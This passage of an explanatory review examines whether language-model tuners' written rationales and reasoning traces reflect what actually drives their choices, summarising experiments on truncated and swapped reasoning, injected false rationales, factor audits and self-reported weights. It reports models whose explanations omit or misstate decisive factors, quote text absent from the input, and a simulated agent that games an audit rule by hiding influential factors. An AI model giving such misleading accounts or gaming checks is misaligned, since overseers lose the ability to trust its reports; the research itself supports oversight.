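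Zeng and Luo stress that they haven't shown the versions to be equivalent. The model's advice also helped in some conditions. When the program picked the new measurements at random, the model's changes improved the ranking by 0.043 over leaving the settings unchanged. Zeng and Luo did not test a one-time recommendation in that setup, so repeated feedback may have helped there.

The program also kept a change to the predictor only if it improved the score in cross-validation, a check on the measurements it already had. Many tuners have a filter like this, and it makes it harder to see how the model used the results, because the whole loop responds to them even if the model's proposals do not. The scores can fully explain why a setting was kept without having affected why the model proposed it.

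### Memory crashes and head starts

In hyperparameter tuning, a crash is about the clearest result a trial can produce. A tuner that learns from its history should soon stop proposing networks that don't fit in memory. Ferreira and colleagues recorded how often this happened in their comparison, which is known as the autoresearch study after the tuning task it used:

| Method | Trials that ran out of memory |
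|---|---|
| LLAMBO, OptunaHub version | 61% |
| Random search | 56% |
| LLAMBO, version based on the original paper | 48% |
| CMA-ES | 16% |
| TPE | 11% |
| Agent choosing values for 14 settings | 1% |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 12% |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Agent editing code, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% |

LLAMBO is a form of Bayesian optimisation in which a language model predicts the scores. Ferreira and colleagues write that both versions of LLAMBO saw the full history, and they infer from the crash rates that small and mid-sized models struggle to keep track of a search. The results fit that view, but there are other explanations. According to their appendix, the OptunaHub version hid failed trials from the part that predicts scores, so its 61% crash rate partly reflects missing information. Both versions also used Qwen3.5-27B without its thinking mode, and a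 model that could reason at length might have done better.

The low crash rates are just as hard to interpret. The agent that chose values for 14 settings almost never crashed, but it hardly moved from the starting configuration, which was already safe. The frontier models that edited code did much better than LLAMBO, and Opus 4.6 came close to the best classical method. Their choices may have depended on earlier crashes, or just on prior knowledge of how much memory a network of a given size needs. Moving the crash labels to different trials would help to separate these explanations, but Ferreira and colleagues didn't do that.

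Their hybrid method, Centaur, shows in more detail how prior knowledge and results can combine in one proposal. CMA-ES runs the search, and on 30% of trials the language model sees CMA-ES's suggestion and internal state and may override the suggestion. In one trial, CMA-ES suggested long-range attention in every layer, a batch size of 61 and 0.208 for one of the learning rates. The model switched to short-range attention, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.3, and the trial set a new best score.

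Ferreira and colleagues attribute the change in attention to knowledge of transformers, and the rounder batch size to knowledge of hardware. Only the learning rate moved towards values that had done well in the search. An explanation that cited earlier trials as the reason for the whole proposal would therefore be correct for one of the three changes.

Rodrigues and colleagues investigated why a language-model tuner appears to start ahead of random search. After one evaluation, their tuner averaged 88.7% accuracy in cross-validation, while random search averaged 83.7%. The 88.7% came entirely from a fixed default configuration that the loop scored before calling the model. Over the next 11 evaluations, the model's proposals added 0.40 points in cross-validation but did not improve accuracy on held-out test data.

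When Rodrigues and colleagues let random search start from the same default, the tuner led by 0.20 points after two evaluations but trailed by 0.37 after twelve. The tuner's rationales contain a reasoned case for each step, even though almost all of the search's accuracy came from a configuration the model hadn't chosen.

That doesn't show that the model ignored the results. On seven of the eight datasets, no method did much better than the default, so even using the results carefully would have brought little gain. On the eighth, random search far outperformed the default and most of the language models, but Claude Haiku's best score was the same after 40 evaluations as after 12. It kept proposing configurations close to what it already favoured, despite dozens of results showing that small changes weren't helping.

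*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) found a similar pattern in a loop that does tune well. Claude Opus 4.6 made most of its improvement in the first round on all four tasks. On an image task with 16 settings, two of three independent runs ended with identical configurations. When tuning XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data, every version of the loop settled in the same conventional region, while CMA-ES, a standard search algorithm, found an unusual configuration that none of them tried.

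Prior knowledge would produce all of this, but good use of the evidence could produce some of it. On a text-classification task, the model read the first training log, concluded that training had not gone far enough, and raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0001. Li calls the changes in that round standard heuristics, so the model might have made them whatever the log contained. But all three runs later reached the same unusual ratio between two settings, and TPE found that ratio too, using only scores. Runs can therefore also agree because they found a good answer.

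Li's best evidence that the model used what it read comes from income data with about three times as many people in one class as in the other. A simpler tuner that saw only past configurations and scores left the setting that corrects for this imbalance near 1 in all three runs. The full agent, which could also read detailed diagnostics, set it to 3 or 4. The final scores differed by only 0.0011, which Li concedes is too small to be reliable with three runs each, but the difference in the setting was consistent.

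The two tuners differed in other ways, including the tools they could use, and Li says the experiments can't separate reasoning from memorised configurations. A developer could test this by giving the agent altered diagnostics that show balanced classes. If it still set the correction to 3, the imbalance it cited would not be the real reason.

### Why a changed proposal is not enough

A rationale that presents earlier results as decisive is faithful only if the choice depended on those results. But two causes can favor the same choice. Suppose the model picked 0.001 because of the trials but would have defaulted to 0.001 if they had favored another value. Swapping in different scores would then leave the proposal unchanged, even though the trials played a part. The rationale would still omit a default that was sufficient by itself, and a reader who believed the rationale would wrongly expect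 different scores to change the proposal.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a choice can depend on the scores in a different way than the explanation says. Suppose a model always takes the best trial and lowers its learning rate. If the scores of trials 1 and 2 are swapped, its proposal changes because a different trial is now the best. The model never compares the two learning rates, so "the lower learning rate gained 3 points" doesn't describe how it chose. The direction of the change would expose this particular rule, since the model would still lower the learning rate when the swapped scores made a lower one appear to lose 3 points.

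Other rules are harder to detect. A model that moves towards whichever learning rate has the higher average score would move in the right direction after the swap, and it might still mention dropout only because the remark was true. Swapping trials 1 and 2 reverses the evidence on both settings at once, so it can't show which comparison affected the proposal.

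## Does the written reasoning produce the choice?

Changing the scores in the history can show that a proposal depended on the results. It doesn't show whether the model got from the results to the proposal by way of the text it wrote. To find that out, researchers interfere with the text itself. Their experiments address three questions that are easy to confuse:

- At what point in its reasoning does the model settle on a choice?
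- If someone changes the text, does the choice change?
- Does a model that has to write out its reasoning choose better?

Written reasoning may not affect a model's choice, or may affect it without making it better. A model might choose a learning rate of 0.001 in its first sentence and write thirty more defending it, in which case the later text changes nothing. Or the text might determine the choice without improving it, as a coin toss does for someone who always follows it.

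Many of the tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or replaced it with filler, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half. The developer could test a tuner the same way, by stopping the model partway through its analysis of the three trials and making it fill in the values at once.

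### When the model settles

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used the cutting method on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. It wrote a reasoning trace before every move. Okcu and colleagues cut the traces from 1,276 decisions at a total of 98,310 points. At each cut, they forced the model to choose left, right, up or down immediately and recorded the probability of each move.

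Commitment is the point after which the model's favourite move stayed the same until the end of the trace. In the median decision, this came 49% of the way through. In the 753 decisions where it was possible to locate where the model announced its move, the favourite had nearly always stabilised before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. A trace can therefore still read like deliberation when the model, if forced to answer, would already give its final choice.

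The earlier text can still affect the choice. In the first tenth of the trace, the move that the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from a random guess among four moves. By the final quarter, the probability was 0.92. The most probable move changed six times on average before it settled. So in most cases the model had not chosen before it started writing, and something that happened while it wrote determined the move.

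The text after the commitment point may also affect the choice. Okcu and colleagues locate that point in hindsight, as the last change of favourite. Any series of changes has a last one, so finding it doesn't show that the later text could not have changed the choice. Suppose the tuner comes to favour 0.001 halfway through its reasoning, then checks whether the higher dropout in trial 3 could have distorted the comparison, and finds no problem. The check didn't change the choice, but it might have. In the grid, the chance that the favourite would differ at the next cut fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the trace to 1.9% in the last tenth, which looks more like a choice settling gradually than a single moment of decision.

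The causes of the changes of favourite are less clear. At points along the trace, Okcu and colleagues asked the model about its current situation, such as whether it was holding the key. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with one of these answers becoming right or wrong, so correcting a mistake about the grid doesn't explain most of the switches. A tuner might similarly switch learning rates without having noticed anything new in the table.

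### Reading the answer in advance

Some researchers try to predict a model's final answer from the network's internal activity before it has written anything. They use a probe, a small classifier trained to make such predictions. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), as cited in Mouseli and Moayedi's *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), found that a probe can sometimes predict the answer before the reasoning begins. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly found that a lean towards yes or no was partly detectable in advance.

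A probe can succeed even if the model has not decided early, because the answer may be easy to guess from the question. In the invented tuning case, a probe could predict 0.001 because models given such a prompt usually choose it. Mouseli and Moayedi trained probes to detect whether Qwen3-8B represented a file as locked, and reached a balanced accuracy of 79%. A much simpler classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 77%.

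The network may also contain information that doesn't control the choice. Okcu and colleagues could predict fairly well from the activity in the last few tokens how decided the model was. But when they pushed this activity in a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as after a random push. Replacing all the activity at up to 12 tokens with activity from another decision worked better, at 20.8%. These failures apply only to the edits they tried, but changing the words was far more effective.

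### Replacing the text

In one test, Okcu and colleagues kept the prompt from one decision, including the correct grid, but paired it with reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They did this 396 times at each of three lengths. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had followed the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had made after its own reasoning.

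Adding one sentence to a partly finished trace, saying that the model's second-choice move was correct, was often enough to change the model's move. The table covers the 201 cases where the second choice wasn't the move the model eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Favourite switched to the asserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
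| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the favourite in only 9.6% of cases.

Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment is more useful for tuning, because it separates the facts in the reasoning from its conclusions. Their agent tidies a small file system. It must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. Occasional notices report that a file's lock has been switched but don't give its new state, so the agent must work that out from the history. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with about 2% with reasoning.

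To see what the action followed, they made pairs of histories that were identical except that one file started locked in one and unlocked in the other. The model wrote reasoning for each version, and they then swapped the two texts. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on 114 pairs:

| The file was | The reasoning was written for | Pairs in which the model moved the file |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | The unlocked version | 45 |
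| Locked | The locked version | 0 |
| Locked | The unlocked version | 43 |

With the borrowed reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved a locked file almost as often as it had moved an unlocked one. The newer Qwen3.5-9B did the same, moving the file in 41 of 104 pairs in both cases. In a harder set, where a later notice had changed whether the file was locked, swapping the reasoning again changed Qwen3-8B's choices but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B's, so even two models from the same developer differ in how closely they follow the written reasoning.

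Mouseli and Moayedi then left each model's own reasoning in place and edited only the statements about the lock. The edits changed the move in just one pair. They conclude that the move appears to follow the conclusions and plan in the reasoning.

Suppose a model has written "the lower learning rate gained 3 points, so try 0.001." If someone changes "gained" to "lost", the model may well still output 0.001, because the text still includes "try 0.001". If someone changes that to "try 0.01", the output probably changes. The value would then come from the recommendation, and the cited result would have no direct effect on it.

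The cited result could still have led to the recommendation. This test edits the text after the model has already drawn its conclusion, so it can miss what the facts contributed while the model was writing. A better test for a tuner would cut the rationale right after the altered fact and let the model write the rest. If the model now recommends a higher learning rate, the fact influenced its recommendation.

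The content of the reasoning mattered in the file task, beyond the extra computation that writing allows. On a set of 400 saved prompts, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts without reasoning and in 6% with its own reasoning. When an equally long row of dots replaced the reasoning, the rate was 47%. With an accurate table of every file's lock, it was still 32%, so the model often failed to act on correct facts it had been given. Each rate comes from 43 to 101 attempts, so the smaller differences are uncertain. A tuner could similarly fail to act on its trial history.

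### Control is not the same as explanation

These experiments show that written text can determine a choice, but they don't prove that the explanation is real, because the text could control the choice and still leave out where the choice came from. Suppose the model writes "0.001 is the natural next step" out of habit and then copies the number into the configuration. Replacing that sentence would change the proposal, even though the sentence doesn't mention the habit.

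*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation causally faithful if the answer depends on the text, and explanatorily faithful if the text reflects how the model decided. Transplants and injected sentences test only causal faithfulness.

A model's written reasoning and its choice can differ widely, as an experiment in *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests. Qwen3-8B had to pick the better action in each of 400 pairs from simulated household tasks. In one condition, the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale as though the model had just written it, and asked only for the final choice. They tested the original model and a version they had trained to recognise an expert's action.

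| Condition | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct after the false rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Followed the false rationale | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The original model followed the false rationale more than four times in five, so the written reasoning strongly influenced its choices. But the model did not do measurably better with its own reasoning than without any.

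Training didn't reward the model for the content of its reasoning, but it made the model far harder to mislead. To resist a false rationale, the model must have some other basis for choosing. That makes it a better agent, but the text in front of it is a less complete guide to what it will do than it would be for a tuner that always followed its rationale.

All these tests also require the model to choose immediately after the altered text. If it could keep reasoning, it might notice that the grid or the trial history contradicts that text and correct itself. The rates therefore probably overstate how much a false sentence in the middle of a long trace would affect the final answer.

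### Reasons left over from earlier trials

Many tuning loops put earlier rationales back into the prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi tested the effect of such text by keeping or deleting their agent's notes from earlier steps. When the agent acted without fresh reasoning, correct notes helped it. For Qwen3-8B, keeping them reduced rule-breaking from 5.25 to 1.5 cases per 100 decisions.

In the next test, some notes were out of date. In 75 cases, a note had correctly described a file as unlocked, but a new notice then announced that its lock had been switched, so the file was now locked. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file 10 times without the notes and 31 times with them. When it had the notes and also wrote fresh reasoning, the number fell only to 21.

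A tuning log has the same weakness. After trial 3, the tuner might record that more dropout hurts, which was true at a learning rate of 0.003. If later trials show that more dropout helps at 0.001, the tuner may still avoid it because of the old note. Its new rationales would cite that note, and its choices really would depend on it, but the note would be out of date.

### Do required reasons improve the search?

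Reasoning helped a lot in the file task, where the agent had to combine several events to work out each lock. That fits the necessity argument, since the work was hard to do without intermediate steps. Evidence from searches that resemble tuning is much less favourable.

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an agent that had to follow the scientific method while writing programs to find motifs, short recurring patterns in DNA where a particular protein binds. Before each change to the program, the agent (GLM-4.7) had to write a hypothesis and a numerical prediction of the score. Afterwards it had to reconcile the prediction with the result. The agent produced a program that outperformed STREME, a standard motif-finding tool, with an average score of 0.842 against 0.803. Smith then tried to find out which steps were responsible.

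He registered the plan in advance, removed parts of the procedure, and ran each version about ten times, with 15 scored attempts per run. For comparison, he collected about 200 independent attempts, in each of which a fresh agent wrote one program and stopped. On average, the best of 15 such attempts would score 0.846 on the same benchmark, a set of 15 small motif problems.

| Version of the loop | Average score after 15 attempts |
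|---|---|
| Only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| No reconciliation of prediction and result | 0.854 |
| No running notes on what works and why | 0.849 |
| None of the scientific-method steps | 0.846 |
| No predictions | 0.843 |
| Full procedure | 0.794 |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the independent attempts. The full procedure did clearly worse and used about 111 million tokens per run, while 15 independent attempts would use about 15 million.

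Two of the seven losing versions in the headline count had none of the scientific-method steps, so their failure is not evidence against requiring reasons. The count also comes from a comparison with only one of Smith's two pools of independent attempts. Against the other pool, only the minimal loop clearly won. Its success shows that repeated attempts can help, but its lead disappeared on a separate benchmark of real DNA, where the best programs from the minimal loop, the full procedure and the independent attempts scored 0.874, 0.877 and 0.876.

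With ten runs per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more between two versions. The gap between the minimal loop and the full procedure is larger than that, but removing just one of predictions, notes or reconciliation raised the score by 0.049 to 0.060, which could be due to chance. Smith had registered the prediction that no reduced version would beat the full one, so the opposite result is a post hoc finding.

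The versions differed only in their prompts, and the agent with the minimal prompt was still free to reason about its next change. The study therefore tested whether requiring a model to fill in hypotheses and predictions helps, not whether reasoning helps. Smith concludes that language-model agents "do not reason their way past what training placed in the weights", but that claim is too broad to rest on one model and one task.

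According to Smith, the required reconciliation changed the content of the agent's edits but not what they achieved. The agent's predictions were also poor. Depending on the version, the actual score fell inside its predicted range between 32% and 61% of the time. Misses were usually on the low side, and the hit rate didn't improve as a run went on. The records contain an orderly series of hypotheses and tests, but the agent doesn't seem to have learned from them to forecast its own results.

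### Optimisers with reasoning on and off

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, compared five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning mode on and off. The models searched seven datasets of proteins, chemical reactions and materials for the best candidate, proposing each new batch after seeing the results so far. A third setup gave the reasoning models a statistical tool that estimates how good each candidate is and how uncertain that estimate is. None of the setups decisively beat the average of the ordinary statistical methods across all the datasets.

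Switching reasoning on changed the proposals. All the models tended to pick candidates close to ones they had already tried, and reasoning made this tendency stronger, even though the models wrote about exploring in 92% of the traces. The models also acted on most of their exploratory ideas, since 94% of these ideas included at least one value that appeared in the next batch.

But these batches didn't explore much. How strongly a trace favoured exploration did not correlate with how new or rare the proposed combinations were. A tuner could similarly write that it will try a new region and then move the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0015. The plan would have produced the proposal, but calling it "exploration" would still mislead the reader.

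Telling the models to consider the whole search space made no difference. The statistical tool helped, and the link between stated and actual exploration became stronger when Akke and colleagues also removed the table of earlier results. They think the candidates in the prompt kept the models' choices close to them, which might also be why shuffling the results did so little harm in the gene searches. The models' choices therefore depended partly on something their reasoning didn't control, even when that reasoning was long and the models acted on it.

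### Reason first or values first

A reason written after the values can't have changed them, but asking for the reason first doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Siegel and colleagues tested both orders (explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain) on questions about common sense and the relation between sentences. The models tended to be more confident in their answers when the explanation came first, because the answer then followed from an explanation.

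Greater confidence doesn't mean that the reasoning is more faithful. In the hidden-cue experiments of Turpin and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues, the reasoning came before the answer but often left out the cue that had changed it. Putting the reason first gives the model no new incentive to mention a default, and the false-rationale experiment shows that a model can follow a bad reason as readily as a good one.

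A developer can test whether the order of reason and choice matters in a particular tuner by swapping the scores of trials 1 and 2 under each order. Suppose that when the reason comes last, the model proposes 0.001 in 40 of 50 runs both before and after the swap, but when the reason comes first, the count falls from 40 to 12. Writing the reason first would then have made the choice more responsive to the results. The developer would still have to check that the rationales in those 12 runs don't cite the trials as the reason for a value the model would have proposed anyway.

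A log doesn't always show steps in the order the model did them. Smith found that when he only told the agent to follow the scientific method, it would write its hypothesis after the fact or skip the prediction. He had to make it save a prediction to a file before it wrote any code. The program that saves a model's reply to a tuning log may also reorder the fields, so the developer needs the original output to know which came first.

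### A short field after a long trace

A reason-first form has a further problem with a reasoning model, which fills in the form only after finishing its trace. The model may consider the three trials at length in the trace, settle on 0.001, and then write the rationale field and the values. If it behaves like the agent in the grid, it will have chosen long before it reaches the form. The rationale would then summarize a decision already made, so moving it above the values would change little.

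When the model has no reasoning trace, as with the code-editing agent in Ferreira and colleagues' main experiments, a rationale placed before the values is the only reasoning that precedes them. The injected sentences suggest that even one line can strongly affect what follows. But the model can't work out much in one line, so the line more likely states a plan the model has already formed, and the model then writes values that match it.

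With an open-weight model, a developer can test whether the proposed values depend on the trace or the rationale field by keeping the trace and replacing only the field, for example with "more dropout may help, so keep the learning rate at 0.003 and try dropout of 0.4." If the model still proposes 0.001 and 0.1, the values follow the trace, not the field. If it proposes 0.003 and 0.4, the field can override the trace, and the developer should check how often the two disagree in normal use. Developers who build tuners on commercial models usually can't run this test because the provider withholds the raw trace. Comparing proposals with thinking on and off would show whether the hidden reasoning changes them, but not which part of it does.

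## Do the stated reasons match the factors that moved the choice?

A rationale can name a factor that affected the proposal and still mislead about how the tuner chose. The tuner's prompt contains the past scores, the network's name, a description of the data and perhaps some default values. If the name mostly determined the proposal and the scores changed it only slightly, the rationale "the lower learning rate gained 3 points" would cite a real cause, but an engineer relying on it would examine the scores when the name mattered more.

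To check whether a model's stated reasons match the factors that influenced its choice, an engineer can change one factor at a time, measure how much the model's proposals shift, and compare that with how often its rationales cite the factor.

### Twenty decisions per factor

Suppose the prompt in the invented case calls the image classifier a ResNet-18, a common type of image network. The engineer runs the fourth turn 20 times with the original prompt, and the model proposes a learning rate of 0.001 in 19. The engineer then changes one factor at a time, runs each version 20 times, and counts the proposals that differ from 0.001.

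| Factor changed | Proposals other than 0.001 | Original rationales citing the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 20 | – |
| Past scores (trials 1 and 2 swapped) | 4 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Network's name (now a vision transformer) | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Description of the data | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Number of trials left | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The name changed the proposals far more than the scores did, but the rationales suggest the opposite. The choice may still be fine, since different types of network often need different learning rates. But an engineer who read only the rationales would think the model was learning from the trials.

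Twenty runs give only rough estimates. If a change alters a share $\Delta$ of proposals in the long run, the standard error after $n$ runs is $\sqrt{\Delta(1-\Delta)/n}$, which is about 9 percentage points for the scores and 10 for the name. So 14 against 1 is a clear difference, but 4 against 1 could easily be chance, and the scores may have had no effect.

The two columns also have different units. Citing the scores in 19 of 20 rationales is not the same as claiming they were 95% of the reason, so comparing the order of the factors is safer than comparing the percentages.

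An engineer with little time might test only the factors that the rationales cite, and would then probably never test the name. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that this habit can also reward a model for leaving out factors that mattered. They simulated an agent that reports how much each factor mattered and loses points when a check disagrees. When the checks went mostly to the factors it reported as important, the agent's best strategy was to report zero influence for 36.9% of the factors that mattered. When a tenth of the checks were reserved for factors chosen regardless of the report, truthful reporting rose to about 98%. Real language models exploited the rule reliably only when the prompt showed them the payoff of each option, so the danger is mainly for a tuner trained on such checks. But any engineer would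 benefit from choosing which factors to test before reading the rationales.

### Comparing effects with mentions

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this kind of comparison into a score. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as two people's ages or incomes, and rewrite the question with one concept removed or changed. The model under test answered each version 50 times. They define the effect of concept $C$ on question $x$ as

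$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_k)\ \|\ P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are the versions in which only $C$ differs, and $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones, and is zero if they are the same. A second quantity, $\text{EE}(x, C)$, is the share of explanations that imply $C$ influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the Pearson correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question:

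$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \text{corr}\big(\text{CE}(x, \cdot),\ \text{EE}(x, \cdot)\big)$$

A value of 1 means that mentions rise exactly in step with effects. A negative value means that the explanations tend to mention weaker concepts more often. In the tuning example, sorting the proposals into "0.001" and "anything else" gives an effect of 0.14 for the scores and 1.50 for the name. The correlation between the four factors' effects and their citation shares in the table is about −0.38.

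One test question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model must say who is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
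| The men's wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models nearly always answered that the question couldn't be decided, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. Without the wealth information, the actions were just as ambiguous, but both models often picked the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the models to avoid judging people by social group. The models' explanations didn't mention this.

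GPT-4o scored −0.34 on this question and GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, even though GPT-3.5 almost never mentioned wealth either. GPT-3.5's score is high because it always mentioned the concept with the strongest effect. A tuner could likewise get a good correlation while leaving out its second most important factor, so the table of effects and mentions is more useful than the score.

On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30, in the same order. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest both times, but the margins of error are too wide for this to be strong evidence that its explanations are more faithful. On the medical questions, for example, its score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.77.

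### Newer models and a stricter question

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested five later ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. They asked each model to match a client, described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisers, and then to rank the three features that had most influenced its choice. In the prompt, they also told the models to consider whether the outcome would change if a feature were different.

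The study measured each feature's necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how often the model picks another adviser when that feature changes. Sufficiency is how often the model picks the same adviser when it sees only that one of the 18 features.

The models' rankings of their three cited features agreed only weakly with the measurements, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency. In 57.6% of responses, the model left out a feature with a higher necessity score than the weakest feature it cited.

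Chance probably inflates that last figure. Each score came from only three runs, and the comparison sets the highest of 15 uncited scores against the lowest of three cited ones. If one factor altered 20% of decisions and another altered 70%, the weaker factor would still score at least as high as the stronger one about one time in six, given three independent runs of each. The comparison has 15 chances to find such a case, so some of the apparent omissions are likely noise.

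Across all clients, the features the models cited most often also had the most influence on average (a correlation of 0.90 for necessity). So the models seem to cite features that generally matter, but to be wrong more often about which features mattered for a particular client. Similarly, a tuner's rationales might give a fair idea of what drives a whole search but be unreliable about any one trial.

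More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which features to cite. Without reasoning, 76% of its responses left out a feature that had a higher sufficiency score than one they cited. At the highest reasoning setting, this fell to 40%. The ranking of the cited features didn't improve as steadily.

Testing for sufficiency is useful in tuning when swapping the scores doesn't change the proposed value because another factor also supports it. If the engineer blanks out every other factor, including the network's name, and the model still proposes 0.001 from the scores, then the scores were sufficient, though not necessary.

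The size of the change also affects how much a factor appears to matter. In a second task, models rated how risky a prompt was. Replacing the top-ranked risk with a very different one changed the rating 71% of the time, while rewording it within the same category did so 31% of the time. An engineer who changes one score by 0.1 points but replaces the network with a completely different type will find that the network's name matters more than the score.

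### Asking the model for its weights

Mentioning a factor in an explanation doesn't show how much weight the model gives it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked for these weights directly, in an experiment that let them check the answers.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between apartments that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five hidden weights, drawn at random between −100 and 100, and always chose the option with the larger total

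$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is how the option scores on it. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of these choices, without ever showing them the weights. Common sense couldn't supply the weights either, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers used a fresh set of choices to estimate the weight each model had learned to give each attribute. Then, in separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

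| Weights reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled by fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's ordinary preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had never seen the choices, guessed the instilled weights hardly better than chance (0.10 and −0.01), so the fine-tuned models were reporting something they had learned in training. In the second row, the models trained on accurate reports for half the characters and were tested on the other half. The last row is more impressive because the training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had instilled.

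These results count against the claim that a model can only guess at its reasons as an outsider would. But for a tuner not trained to report its weights, the most comparable figures are 0.46 and 0.40, for ordinary preferences. A correlation of 0.46 means the reports account for about a fifth of the variation in the weights. Even that may overstate how well the model knows its own weights, since it can guess many ordinary preferences from general knowledge.

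The task was also easier than writing a tuning rationale. The prompt listed five attributes, all relevant, and the model had to give a number for each. A tuner has to decide what to mention, and it may be responding to things that hardly look like reasons, such as the order of the rows. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test other kinds of decision, and they don't claim that the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning may have taught the models both the preferences and a habit of describing them.

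A developer could still use the method by measuring what influences the tuner's proposals and then training it on reports that match. Without that training, the evidence suggests that the weights a tuner reports will be better than random guesses, but it doesn't justify relying on them.

### Deleting what the explanation cites

When a statistical model is simple enough, its explanation comes directly from the calculation. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, compared such explanations with those of language models. The task was to predict from a clinical trial's written plan whether the trial would finish or stop early.

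The statistical model was a probe that added up contributions from named concepts, such as a requirement to confirm a cancer diagnosis under the microscope. It detected these concepts in the internal activity of a small language model reading the plan. Its explanation listed the five largest contributions and the passage behind each. Two language models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, made their own predictions and quoted up to five passages as evidence.

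Shen deleted the passages that each explanation cited and compared the change in the prediction with the change after deleting the same amount of text at random. Deleting the cited passages had 2.6 times the effect of random deletion for the probe, 1.4 times for deepseek-v4-flash and 1.2 times for GPT-5.6-terra. In 37% of cases, deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability after all the evidence it had cited was deleted. Between 16% and 19% of the language models' quotations couldn't be found in the plan.

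The probe should do best in this comparison, since its explanation is a list of its own largest terms. More surprisingly, all three had ratios between 1.8 and 1.9 on a second task, estimating how many participants a trial would enrol. A low ratio doesn't prove that a citation was false, because if a plan gives the same fact twice, deleting one passage leaves the model with the other.

In a longer tuning history, an engineer could delete the two trials that a rationale cites and check whether the proposal shifts more than it does after deleting two other trials. Here too, the lack of a larger shift would not prove that the model ignored the cited trials, because another trial with a similar learning rate and score may contain the same information.

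### Influence that depends on the rest of the prompt

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied what moves an agent's actions, but didn't examine its explanations. Across 450 tasks, the researchers added a statement to the prompt and changed only the label that marked its source as trusted or untrusted. Changing the label altered what the agents did in 5.4% of cases when the statement argued against the correct action, and in 1.7% when it supported that action. Marking an opposing statement as untrusted reduced its effect by about half.

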